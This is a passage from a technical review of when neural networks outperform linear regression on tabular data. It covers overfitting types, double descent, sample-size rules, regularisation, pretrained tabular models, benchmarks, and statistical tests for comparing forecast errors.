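A network beyond the peak may fit every training outcome exactly, including the noise, and still predict well. How much fitting the noise raises test error depends on the method. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by what happens to test error as the number of training rows grows without limit while the number of inputs stays fixed.

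| Type | Test error with unlimited data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reaches the lowest possible error | Networks stopped early, kernel regression with a ridge penalty |
| Tempered | Settles above the lowest possible error | Networks trained to an exact fit, nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit, or for classes is no better than guessing | Least squares with as many inputs as rows |

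The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the outcome of the most similar training case, is a simple example of tempered overfitting. With unlimited data, the neighbour has almost the same expected outcome as the new case, but its actual outcome includes its own noise. The new case's noise and the neighbour's noise each add $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error, for a total of $2\sigma^2$.

Very wide networks may suffer less. In theory, as a ReLU network becomes infinitely wide, its predictions approach those of a kernel method, a linear regression on transformed inputs. If the data have $d$ dimensions, Mallinar and colleagues calculate that this kernel method, fitted exactly to unlimited data, has an expected squared error of about

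$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

With 20 dimensions, fitting all the noise raises the error by only 5 per cent. The derivation uses approximations from physics, but simulations closely match its result.

Experiments with real networks fit the same pattern. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks with four layers of 500 units on outcomes that were pure noise around a constant value of 1. Test error quickly came close to the lowest possible level. It began to rise once training error had fallen below the noise variance, and it settled at a higher level even with more data. Predicting the training mean would have been almost optimal here, so a network trained to fit its data exactly can do worse than a constant guess, however many training examples it has. Stopping training early avoided most of the extra error. They found similar results on photographs and house numbers with some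 deliberately wrong labels, though all their datasets were of moderate size.

When the true relationship is curved, linear regression also has an excess error that stays above zero however much data it has, because its bias never goes away. With unlimited data, a network fitted exactly will predict better than the regression only if fitting the noise adds less error than the regression's squared bias. If the noise variance is 100 and the squared bias is 4, the regression predicts better than a network in 20 dimensions, where fitting the noise was calculated to add 5 per cent of the noise variance, or an excess error of 5. The network would predict better if the researcher stopped its training early enough to avoid fitting the noise.

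### The case against warnings about overfitting

A standard statistics textbook, which Belkin and colleagues quote, warns that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly". Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a leading critic of such warnings. He helped write the random-label study, the study of rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and the analysis of Kaggle contests.

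Those studies are strong evidence against the classical advice to avoid fitting the training data exactly, use fewer parameters than rows, and look at the test set only once. Developers of image classifiers ignored all of this for years, and their models kept improving, even on freshly collected test images. Networks that could memorise random labels still predicted well when trained on true ones, and repeated scoring on the same test set did little harm in Kaggle contests.

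On this view, the word "overfitting" can mislead researchers about why a model failed. A researcher who blames the model's size may switch to a smaller one that fails in the same way, because the real fault is a leaked input or a change in the population. The remaining advice is to try models of any size, score them on held-out data that resemble future cases, and keep the best.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity but denies that this calls for a new theory. Wilson reproduces double descent and exact fits to noise with linear models. For example, a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise exactly. In another test, a degree-15 polynomial with such a penalty predicted as well as or better than both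 a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, at every training size and for all three true functions. Wilson calls this preference for simple solutions a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent complicated curves but uses them only when the data require it.

Wilson also points to a decades-old guarantee. Suppose a researcher assigns each possible model $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. For an error rate between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

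$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Test error here means the expected error on new cases from the same source. A model that compresses to a small file can have a large prior weight, however many parameters it has. With 50,000 rows, we can be 95 per cent confident that a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a test error at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. With 1,000 rows, the margin is 60 points, which is too wide to be useful. To compress to 1,000 bits, even a network with only 705 parameters would have to average less than two bits per parameter. The guarantee helps to explain why large networks succeed on large datasets, but it is of little use for small ones.

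Wilson says that nobody fully understands why larger networks tend to find simpler solutions. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) offers evidence that they do. It measures complexity separately for training cases and new cases, and finds that larger networks do not necessarily apply more complex functions to new cases. If complexity on new cases is the right measure, double descent is compatible with the classical U-shaped curve.

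Recht's case is most persuasive for large collections of clearly labelled images, which supplied much of the evidence, and less so for a few hundred rows with noisy outcomes. In such small tables, irrelevant inputs like the 50 that doubled the test error of an unpenalised regression are a realistic danger, and the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues show that fitting noise worsens networks' predictions too. But the classical rules are also too crude for small tables, because a model with more parameters than rows can do well with the right penalty. In either setting, held-out data can settle the choice between models if there is enough of it.

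### Events per variable

Medical researchers often judge sample size by events per variable. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the number of cases with the rarer result divided by the number of candidate inputs. If 100 out of 1,000 patients return to hospital and there are 20 candidate inputs, there are five events per variable. Researchers count events instead of patients because the 900 patients who did not return add little information about what distinguishes the 100 who did.

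In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (2014), van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg compared how much data different methods need. They built large artificial populations from three groups of patients, two with head injuries and one with head and neck cancer, and trained models on samples of increasing size. Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Even at more than 200, neural networks, support vector machines and random forests were unstable and performed much better on the training data than on new data. They concluded that these methods may need over ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression.

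With 20 inputs, a regression that needs 20 to 50 events per variable needs 400 to 1,000 events, and a neural network that needs more than 200 per variable needs more than 4,000. If one patient in ten has the event, that means 4,000 to 10,000 patients for the regression and more than 40,000 for the network. Few of the clinical studies in the reviews of machine learning have close to 40,000 patients.

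Van der Ploeg and colleagues examined how much data each method needs before its AUC levels off and its training AUC becomes trustworthy. A network can predict better than a regression well before either happens, so these numbers are not a rule for choosing between models. Events per variable also doesn't account for the strength of the signal, the correlation between inputs or the amount of regularisation, all of which change how many rows a model needs.

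### Where a network overtakes a linear model

A learning curve, which plots validation error against the number of training rows, answers the question more directly. Suppose each model's squared bias stays fixed while its variance falls in proportion to the number of rows. If the variances at $n_0$ rows are $V_{\text{net}}$ and $V_{\text{lin}}$, and the squared biases are $B_{\text{net}}$ and $B_{\text{lin}}$, the two curves cross at

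$$n^* = n_0\,\frac{V_{\text{net}} - V_{\text{lin}}}{B_{\text{lin}} - B_{\text{net}}}$$

In the earlier invented example, the regression had squared bias 4 and variance 1, and the network had squared bias 1 and variance 8, so the network overtakes the regression once there are $7/3$ (about 2.3) times as many rows. The denominator, 3 in this example, is close to zero if the true relationship is nearly linear, and the network may then need far more rows than the researcher could collect.

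A researcher can look for the crossing by plotting both models' learning curves together, using several random subsets at each size to show how much the results vary by chance. Both models need retuning at every size, because the best penalty for 250 rows is usually too strong for 2,000. The formula only roughly predicts where the curves will cross, since a network's bias can also change with more data.

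Buckman's *Deep Learning Is Better Than Linear Regression* gives a teaching example in which a neural network outperforms linear regression at every training size. The task has 256 inputs between −1 and 1 and an outcome between 0 and 1. Buckman started with 1,000 training rows, used 40,000 test rows, and measured the share of test variance that each model left unexplained.

| Model | Test variance left unexplained |
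|---|---|
| Linear regression, 1,000 rows, best ridge penalty | 62% |
| Linear regression, more rows, no penalty | 58% |
| Linear regression with squared inputs added | 52% |
| Linear regression with all squares and pairwise products | 33% |
| Small network, about 9,800 parameters | 12% |
| Largest network, four layers of 512 units | 7% |

Each table row after the first gives the best result over a range of training sizes, and these best results came with the larger datasets. The squared inputs helped only with at least 2,500 training examples. Adding the full set of products brought the regression to 33,152 inputs and, surprisingly, improved its predictions even on the smallest datasets. The small network still did better with less than a third as many parameters, because it could learn which combinations of inputs to use. With 1,000 training examples, the network showed double descent over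 training time. Its test error rose after about 250 steps, started to fall again after 2,000, and by 200,000 was lower than it had ever been.

The linear models in this comparison could have been stronger. Buckman tuned a ridge penalty for the original 256 inputs but dropped it before adding squares and products, even though the added inputs would have made it most useful. Keeping the penalty would probably not have closed the gap between 33 and 12 per cent on the largest datasets, but it might have changed the results on the smaller ones.

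The amount of noise matters more for whether the result applies to other tasks. Since the best network explained 93 per cent of the test variance, noise can account for at most about 7 per cent. With so little noise, a flexible model has little to overfit and much structure to learn. Buckman's conclusion that a large enough network will keep improving with size is therefore plausible for tasks like this one. It doesn't carry over to an outcome that is mostly noise, where a linear model's error may never fall as low as that of a constant guess, even after the second descent.

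### A comparison in which more data favoured the baselines

More training rows do not always help a more complicated method catch up with a simpler one. In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) compared methods for generating artificial patient or customer records, which organisations can use when they cannot share real ones. The study tested three deep generators and four simple baselines on eight public datasets, using between 200 and 20,000 training rows. To score each generator, Shrivastava trained three standard classifiers on its artificial rows and measured their average AUC on real ones. Shrivastava fixed the hypotheses, tuning budget and analysis in advance.

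The best baseline beat every deep generator in 62 per cent of the comparisons with 200, 500 or 1,000 rows, and in all those with 2,000 or more. On a diabetes survey, for example, the best deep generator led by 0.755 to 0.739 with 200 rows, but a baseline led by 0.807 to 0.805 with 20,000. Shrivastava had expected the baselines to have their largest advantage on the smallest samples. The usual winner was a form of SMOTE, which makes new rows by interpolating between similar real ones.

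The gap between the top two methods was smaller than the variation between random seeds in 81 per cent of all comparisons, including those on four further datasets that were small to begin with. SMOTE's rows also stay close to the real records, which makes them useful for training but leaks more private information. Each deep generator had a fixed length of training, so some may have had too little on the larger samples.

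The study tests generators, not networks that predict an outcome, and SMOTE is not a linear regression, so the results can't locate the crossing point for an ordinary prediction task. They do show a problem with relying on learning curves from other people's data. On the four datasets that were originally small, all of them clinical, a deep generator came first on two and tied for first on a third. The ranking of methods on these datasets agreed only moderately with the ranking on similarly sized subsets of the large datasets, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.57 to 0.64. A researcher with 300 patients therefore learns more from cross-validating both models on those patients than from a learning curve based on subsets of a survey of 250,000 people.

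## Network architecture, regularisation and tuning

A network's learning curve depends on how the network is built and trained, so another design may need far fewer training rows to overtake a linear model. Even if the true relationship is exactly linear and the network can represent it, ordinary training usually produces a curved function.

### Three sources of error

Let $R(f)$ be the expected squared error of a function $f$ on new cases. Let $f_0$ be the true average outcome, $f_A$ the best function the architecture can represent, $f_{\min}$ the one with the lowest training error, and $f_T$ the one that training actually produces. The network's error beyond the unavoidable noise is then

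$$R(f_T)-R(f_0)=\underbrace{R(f_A)-R(f_0)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\min})-R(f_A)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(f_T)-R(f_{\min})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error comes from using a formula that cannot match the true relationship, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Estimation error comes from choosing a function by its fit to a limited, noisy sample. Optimisation error comes from ending training before it reaches the lowest training error. It can be negative, because stopping early may also make the network fit less noise.

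Least squares solves directly for the coefficients that minimise training error, so it has no optimisation error. If the true relationship is linear, neither the regression nor a ReLU network has any approximation error. If the network then predicts worse out of sample, the difference must come from estimation and optimisation error.

Suppose training reaches the regression's predictions, with two of 32 hidden units reproducing the linear function and the other 30 having output coefficients of zero. The regression's residuals are uncorrelated with the inputs, but they nearly always have small chance correlations with the nonlinear outputs of the 30 idle units. Adjusting the idle units' coefficients slightly therefore lowers the training error, so gradient descent moves away from the linear solution. A network that starts from random weights is even less likely to end up at the linear solution.

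| Change to the network | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | Falls | Can rise or fall, as double descent shows | Usually falls |
| More layers | Falls most for relationships built up in stages | Can rise or fall | Often rises, unless shortcuts between layers make training easier |
| ReLU instead of sigmoid units | Falls for straight or kinked relationships, may rise for smooth ones | Depends on the data | Usually falls, because sigmoid units barely respond once their input is large |
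| Standardised inputs | No change | Changes which inputs a penalty shrinks most | Falls |

Comparing the training errors of the network and the linear regression helps to identify why the network performs worse. A higher training error for the network suggests poor optimisation or too much regularisation, which is probably why the power-grid network predicted little more than each node's average. If the network has a lower training error but a higher validation error, estimation error is the more likely cause.

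### Scaling, weight decay and early stopping

The first control to try is standardising the inputs, which means subtracting each input's training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. Linear regression shows why this matters for gradient descent. With uncorrelated, centred inputs, a starting value of zero and a step size of $\eta$ on half the mean squared error, the coefficient on input $j$ after $t$ steps is

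$$\beta_j^{(t)}=\hat\beta_j\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda_j)^t\right]$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the least-squares coefficient and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the input. The steps diverge if $\eta\lambda_j$ exceeds 2. If one input has a variance of 10,000 and another has a variance of 1, the step size has to stay below 0.0002. At 0.0001, the second coefficient has covered less than 10 per cent of the distance to its least-squares value after 1,000 steps. With both inputs standardised and a step size of 0.1, both coefficients have covered 99.5 per cent of it after 50 steps. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, reduce this problem but do not always remove it.

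Weight decay adds a penalty to the mean squared error that training minimises. The penalty is $\lambda\sum w^2$, the sum of the squared weights times a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher tunes on validation data. A very strong penalty pushes the network towards a constant prediction, not towards linear regression. Sigmoid units are nearly linear when their weights are small, so a moderate penalty can make them behave more like a linear regression. Shrinking the weights doesn't make ReLU units more linear in this way, because halving a unit's weights and intercept leaves its bend in the same place.

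Early stopping tracks the validation error during training and keeps the weights from the step where it was lowest. In linear regression, stopping after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ acts much like a ridge penalty of $1/(\eta t)$ on the same scale. The table compares 100 steps of size 0.01 with a ridge penalty of 1.

| Variance of the input | Share of the coefficient kept by early stopping | Share kept by ridge |
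|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 91% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |

Both methods shrink coefficients most in the directions where the training data vary least, which is where noise most easily distorts least-squares estimates. When inputs are correlated, the same formula applies to uncorrelated combinations of them, so early stopping still has this effect after standardisation. The main drawback of early stopping is that it uses up validation rows.

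### Dropout and averaging over random seeds

Dropout switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, so the network can't rely on a few units working together. All the units are active when it makes predictions. In linear regression with standardised, uncorrelated inputs, randomly dropping 15 per cent of the inputs, and scaling up the rest to compensate, has the same expected effect as a ridge penalty that multiplies every least-squares coefficient by 0.85. This shrinkage doesn't depend on the number of training rows, so a dropout rate that suits 250 rows may be too high for 25,000.

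Two networks with identical settings but different random seeds start from different weights and give different predictions. Averaging several runs removes part of this variation, and for squared error the gain has an exact formula:

$$\text{error of the average}=\text{average error of the runs}-\text{variance of their predictions}$$

If three runs of a network with different seeds predict 10, 12 and 14 and the outcome is 13, their squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, an average of 3.67. The average prediction is 12, with a squared error of 1, and the difference of 2.67 is the variance of the three predictions. Because variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average prediction is never higher than the average squared error of the runs, although a single lucky run may have a lower one. Averaging over seeds doesn't reduce bias, or errors that all the runs share because they learned from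 the same rows.

### A direct linear path

None of these controls makes linear regression the network's default. A direct linear path does, by adding the network's output to a regression:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_jx_j+a\,h(x)$$

The researcher first fits the coefficients by ridge regression, then trains the network $h$ to predict the residuals. The multiplier $a$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the network's correction to use. Weight decay on $h$ pulls the predictions towards those of the regression instead of towards a constant.

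The residuals should come from cross-validation, with each row predicted by a regression that was not trained on it. On the regression's own training rows, the residuals are too small and would give the network a distorted target. If $r_i$ is the regression's residual for validation case $i$ and $h_i$ is the network's prediction of it, the value of $a$ with the lowest validation error is

$$a=\frac{\sum_i r_ih_i}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

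The researcher rounds a negative value up to 0, which leaves the plain regression, and a value above 1 down to 1.

A network that is too noisy to replace a linear regression can still improve it if only part of the network's correction is added. In an invented example, the curve that the regression misses adds 4 to its expected squared error. The network estimates this curve with an error that is unrelated to the curve and has a variance of 7. Adding the full correction replaces the 4 with 7, which makes the predictions worse, but adding 36 per cent of it reduces the 4 to about 2.5.

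The design helps most when the relationship is largely linear with some curvature, and there are too few rows for a network to learn both parts from scratch. It helps much less on strongly nonlinear tasks like Buckman's, because the network still has to learn most of the relationship. If the residuals are pure noise, the best value of $a$ is zero, although tuning on a small validation set may select a positive value by chance.

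### Irrelevant inputs and rotation

In 2022, the strongest models on tabular data were usually tree-based. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree ensembles with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main tests. They tried about 400 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset. The tree ensembles performed better at every tuning budget, so more tuning of the same kind would probably not have let the networks catch up.

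The benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues provides little evidence about linear regression, because it leaves out the datasets where a linear model would have been most competitive. They excluded a dataset as too easy if a default linear or logistic regression scored within 5 per cent of both a default network and default boosted trees.

They then changed the datasets to find out why the networks did worse than the trees. Removing the least important inputs narrowed the gap between the trees and a ResNet (a feed-forward network with shortcuts between layers), while adding columns of random noise widened it. Smoothing the outcomes in the training data made the trees' predictions worse but barely affected the networks', which suggests that the networks had not been learning irregular patterns that the trees could learn.

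The most revealing test rotated the data, which replaces the inputs with mixtures of them without losing any information. For example, standardised age and weight become 0.6 × age + 0.8 × weight and 0.6 × weight − 0.8 × age. After random rotations, the trees' accuracy dropped sharply while the ResNet's hardly changed, and the networks did better than the trees.

A training method is rotationally invariant if rotating the inputs in both the training and test data leaves its predictions unchanged. A plain feed-forward network trained by gradient descent has this property, apart from random variation, because each hidden unit mixes the inputs, the random starting weights have no preferred direction, and rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises. A decision tree lacks this property because it splits on one input at a time, such as whether age is above 60.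 After a rotation, it needs many small steps to approximate the same boundary.

If only three of a table's 100 columns matter, a random rotation spreads their signal across all 100. A rotationally invariant method predicts equally well from the original and rotated tables, so it gains nothing from 97 of the original columns being useless. It needs enough rows to learn about all 100 directions. In 2004, Andrew Ng proved that the number of rows any such method needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs.

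Least squares and ridge regression are rotationally invariant too, so this property alone can't explain why a network predicts worse than ridge on the same columns. But a network with 32 hidden units has 32 weights to learn for each irrelevant column, while the regression has one. Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients, is not rotationally invariant and can set many of them to exactly zero. A researcher who suspects that most columns are irrelevant can use lasso or a tree ensemble to select inputs within each training fold before fitting a network.

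### Evidence for large and plain networks

Large networks do not necessarily fail on small tabular datasets. In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) trained the same network on 116 classification datasets, with a median of 601 training rows, without tuning it for any of them. The network had ten hidden layers of 100 units and averaged 155 parameters per training row.

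Without explicit regularisation, the network usually fitted its training data perfectly. Even so, a random forest beat it on only 72 of the 116 datasets, with an average lead of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy. Dropout narrowed the lead to 1.5 points. On one dataset, the network reached 90.3 per cent accuracy, while the forest reached 62.9 per cent, which was worse than always predicting the most common class.

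Olson and colleagues suggest that a large network works partly like an average of smaller ones. In a simulation with 400 training points, they split a network's final layer into eight smaller networks that each fitted the training data perfectly. The eight had test accuracies of 79 to 82 per cent, but their mistakes differed enough for the full network to reach 85 per cent. The best possible accuracy was about 90 per cent.

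The study is good evidence against the idea that a network with far more parameters than rows must predict badly. But it had no linear baseline, so a regression may also have predicted well on some of the datasets. It also measured only accuracy, which doesn't penalise badly overconfident probabilities.

Kadra and others argued in 2021 that plain feed-forward networks mainly lacked the right regularisation. According to Grinsztajn and colleagues, Kadra's team searched over 13 regularisation techniques for the best combination on each dataset and reported state-of-the-art results. Grinsztajn and colleagues did not test this method in their 2022 benchmark, so their results don't contradict the claim.

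Later results for well-tuned plain networks support it. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets with random, time-ordered and grouped splits. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating from pairwise comparisons in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. RealMLP is a feed-forward network with carefully chosen default settings. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average.

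| Method | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1283 | 10.3% |
| TabPFN-2.6, pretrained | 1224 | 9.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned and averaged | 1208 | 12.4% |
| TabICLv2, pretrained | 1205 | 9.8% |
| RealMLP, default settings | 1056 | 15.8% |
| Linear model, tuned and averaged | 889 | 26.3% |
| Linear model, default settings | 792 | 29.7% |

Tuning and averaging raised RealMLP from well below the tuned trees to first place, so a comparison using only default settings can make a network look much weaker than it is. The linear model also improved but stayed far behind, and its three versions together came first on the equivalent of about six of the 142 datasets.

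An untuned or older network has a smaller advantage over regression. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Machine and Deep Learning Across Diverse Tabular Datasets* (Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik, 2024) ranked 20 methods on 111 datasets. A plain feed-forward network had an average rank of 9.6, against 11.6 for linear or logistic regression, but regression was among the best three methods on 16 datasets and the network on 13.

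### Networks pretrained on many tables

TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 are tabular foundation models, which are trained on a very large number of tables before they are applied to the user's data. Most of these tables are synthetic. To make one, a program draws a random set of relationships between columns, adds noise and generates rows. The network receives the inputs and outcomes of some rows and predicts the outcomes of the others. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error, then repeats this with new tables.

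The weights usually stay fixed after that. A user supplies the whole training table together with the new cases, and the network predicts their outcomes without any further training. This is called in-context learning. In theory, the best possible prediction averages over all the relationships that the generating program could have produced:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\varphi)\,p(\varphi\mid D)\,d\varphi$$

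Here $D$ is the user's training table and $\varphi$ is one possible relationship, weighted by how plausible it is given that table. If every synthetic table had a linear relationship with normally distributed coefficients and noise, this average would equal the prediction of a ridge regression with the ideal penalty. With more varied tables, the network learns a more general kind of shrinkage. It can learn, for example, that a strong pattern in 50 noisy rows is often a coincidence, or that many columns are useless.

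When a network is trained from scratch, only the user's rows and settings such as weight decay can keep it from fitting noise. A pretrained network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, but it doesn't fit any of them to the noise in the user's data. This protection depends on the synthetic tables used for pretraining. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the method, found that adding uninformative inputs hurt the method's predictions, and suggested including more such inputs in the synthetic tables.

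Pretrained models now clearly lead on ordinary tables of up to 100,000 rows. The main leaderboard is TabArena, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues introduced in *TabArena* (2025) with 51 datasets selected from 1,053. Prior Labs (2026), in *TabPFN-3.5*, gives these Elo ratings for its September model and its conventional competitors:

| Method | 36 datasets, up to 10,000 training rows | 15 datasets, 10,000 to 100,000 training rows |
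|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1796 | 2293 |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1455 | 1608 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and averaged | 1372 | 1572 |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1349 | 1600 |

The ratings imply that TabPFN-3.5 beats the tuned RealMLP in about 88 per cent of comparisons on the smaller datasets and 98 per cent on the larger ones. Over the full benchmark, tuning and fitting RealMLP took about 2,950 seconds per 1,000 training rows, while TabPFN-3.5 took less than two seconds. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that by November two other pretrained models, Kumo Tabular and LimiX-2, were almost tied at the top. They are also within ten points of each other on a leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a competing model.

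Most of these figures come from the models' developers, who can choose designs based on their scores on public benchmarks. Such selection is unlikely to explain all of so large a lead, but the lead can still reverse on individual datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the boosted-tree method XGBoost outscored TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and by 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU.

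### Large tables, new groups and later dates

TabArena uses random splits, which suit pretrained models. Purucker and colleagues tested harder conditions and ranked 28 entries on each dataset. The best pretrained model ranked about 8 places worse on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and 6 places worse when the test set contained new groups, such as patients from another hospital. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which develops pretrained models, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

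On the 21 datasets with time-ordered splits, the tuned and averaged RealMLP came first overall. Twelve of these datasets had more than 100,000 rows. After adjusting for size and other properties, time order worsened the best pretrained model's rank by only 0.2 places, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.8 places better to 3.1 worse. Size therefore explains most of that model's apparent weakness on time-ordered data, but only nine of the datasets were smaller, which is too few to rule out a real effect of time order. Time order could matter because old rows that resemble a new case may have outdated outcomes, a problem *TabDivER* (2026) calls retrieval drift.

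Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps, partly because its synthetic tables include more grouped data. On BeyondArena datasets of up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best conventional models under grouped and time-ordered splits. Tuned and averaged feed-forward networks still lead on the full sets of grouped, time-ordered and large datasets. The grouped result depends on a change to the benchmark's procedure that gave TabPFN-3.5 the group labels, such as which hospital each row came from. This change moved it from sixth place to first on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows.

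## Testing whether a difference in error is real

A small lead on one test set may be luck, and that includes the selected regressions' lead over the best-fitting network in the dietary study.

### Paired differences

To test whether a difference in error is real, researchers take each test case and subtract one model's loss, such as its squared error, from the other's. They then divide the average difference by its standard error.

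Suppose a network and a regression each make 60 monthly forecasts. The regression's loss is higher by 0.05 on average, and the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the months are independent, the standard error is 0.4/√60, or 0.052, and the t-statistic is 0.97. The usual threshold is 1.96, so chance could easily explain the network's lead. With the same average and spread, reaching 1.96 would take

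$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.4}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 246$$

independent months, or more than 20 years. Even then, a network whose true advantage was 0.05 would pass the test only about half the time, because the estimated advantage comes out too low as often as too high. An 80 per cent chance of passing takes about 502 months.

Pairing matters because months that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. If each model's losses have a standard deviation of 2 and the correlation between them is 0.98, their monthly differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. A researcher who treated the losses as two separate samples would get a standard error of 0.37 and a t-statistic of only 0.14.

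The standard error also has to reflect any dependence between test cases. When many rows share a patient or a date, the simplest remedy is to average the differences within each group and test the averages. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) averages the differences for daily forecasts within each month and tests the monthly series.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Forecasts for several months ahead are dependent even with one row per month. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February cover eleven of the same months, so one shock can spoil both. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test in 1995 that allows for this. Let $\bar d$ be the average of $n$ loss differences, $h$ the number of steps ahead, and $\hat\gamma_k$ the estimated covariance between differences $k$ periods apart:

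$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

For one-step forecasts, the sum has no terms, so the test is the ordinary paired test. If the 60 forecasts in the example were made three months ahead, and their differences had correlations of 2/3 one month apart and 1/3 two months apart, the variance would triple and the t-statistic would fall from 0.97 to 0.56.

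The test tends to find too many differences in small samples. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses a standard correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold. It multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With 60 forecasts, the correction shrinks the statistic by less than 1 per cent one month ahead and by 19 per cent twelve months ahead.

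The estimated variance can be negative, which makes the statistic impossible to compute. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this happens often with multi-step forecasts and realistic sample sizes. The Newey-West estimate avoids negative values by giving distant lags less weight. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) applies that estimate to 730 test days with seven lags, because electricity prices follow a weekly pattern.

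### When one model contains the other

The Diebold-Mariano test can mislead when the larger model includes the smaller one as a special case. If the extra inputs are useless, their true coefficients are zero, and the two models would make identical forecasts if those coefficients were known. But estimating them from a limited sample raises the larger model's expected test error, so a test whose null hypothesis is equal error is biased against the larger model.

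Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, work out the size of this handicap. Let $\hat y_1$ and $e_1$ be the smaller model's forecast and error, and $\hat y_2$ and $e_2$ the larger model's. Since $e_2 = e_1 + (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)$, expanding the square gives

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = -2e_1(\hat y_1 - \hat y_2) - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2$$

If the extra inputs carry no signal, they can't predict the smaller model's errors, so the first term averages about zero. The second term is never positive, and it is the price of the extra estimates. Clark and West add it back:

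$$f = e_1^2 - \left[e_2^2 - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2\right]$$

The researcher then tests whether the average of $f$ is above zero. The test is one-sided, with a threshold of 1.645 at the 5 per cent level.

Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations with useless extra inputs, using tests that should have given false positives 10 per cent of the time. The median false-positive rate was 0.8 per cent for the raw difference and 8 per cent for the corrected difference. In another simulation, the extra input truly explained about 5 per cent of the variance. With 120 months for estimation and 360 forecasts, the raw test detected it 3 per cent of the time and the corrected test 19 per cent.

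They also forecast quarterly growth in American GDP from 1985 to 2004. The smaller model used the previous quarter's growth, and the larger one added four lags of an index of economic activity. When they refitted both models on a moving window, the larger had a slightly higher mean squared error, 3.93 against 3.89. The correction lowered the larger model's error by more than a full point, and the corrected t-statistic was 2.07. The index therefore contained information about growth, even though adding it had made the forecasts slightly worse.

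### Containing information and predicting better

The Clark-West test can detect an input's effect even when including that input makes predictions worse. Suppose the outcome depends on one standardised input with a coefficient of 0.08, the noise variance is 1, and the smaller model always predicts zero. Leaving out the input adds $0.08^2 = 0.0064$ to the expected squared error, while estimating its coefficient from 100 training rows adds about 0.01. The larger model's expected squared error is therefore higher by about 0.0036. But the expected value of the average of $f$ is $2 \times 0.0064 = 0.0128$, so with enough test cases the test will almost certainly detect the input. The larger model is expected to predict better once there are more than about 156 training rows.

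Someone who has to choose a model now, with the data available, should look at the raw difference. Clark gives the same advice in the forum thread *Clark-McCracken test*, where he recommends forecasting with the smaller model if it is the true one. The two aims correspond to two bodies of theory, which Clark and McCracken (2010) review in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*. One, which Kenneth West began in 1996, compares models at their true coefficients. The other, from Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, compares forecasts as researchers actually make them, including estimation error.

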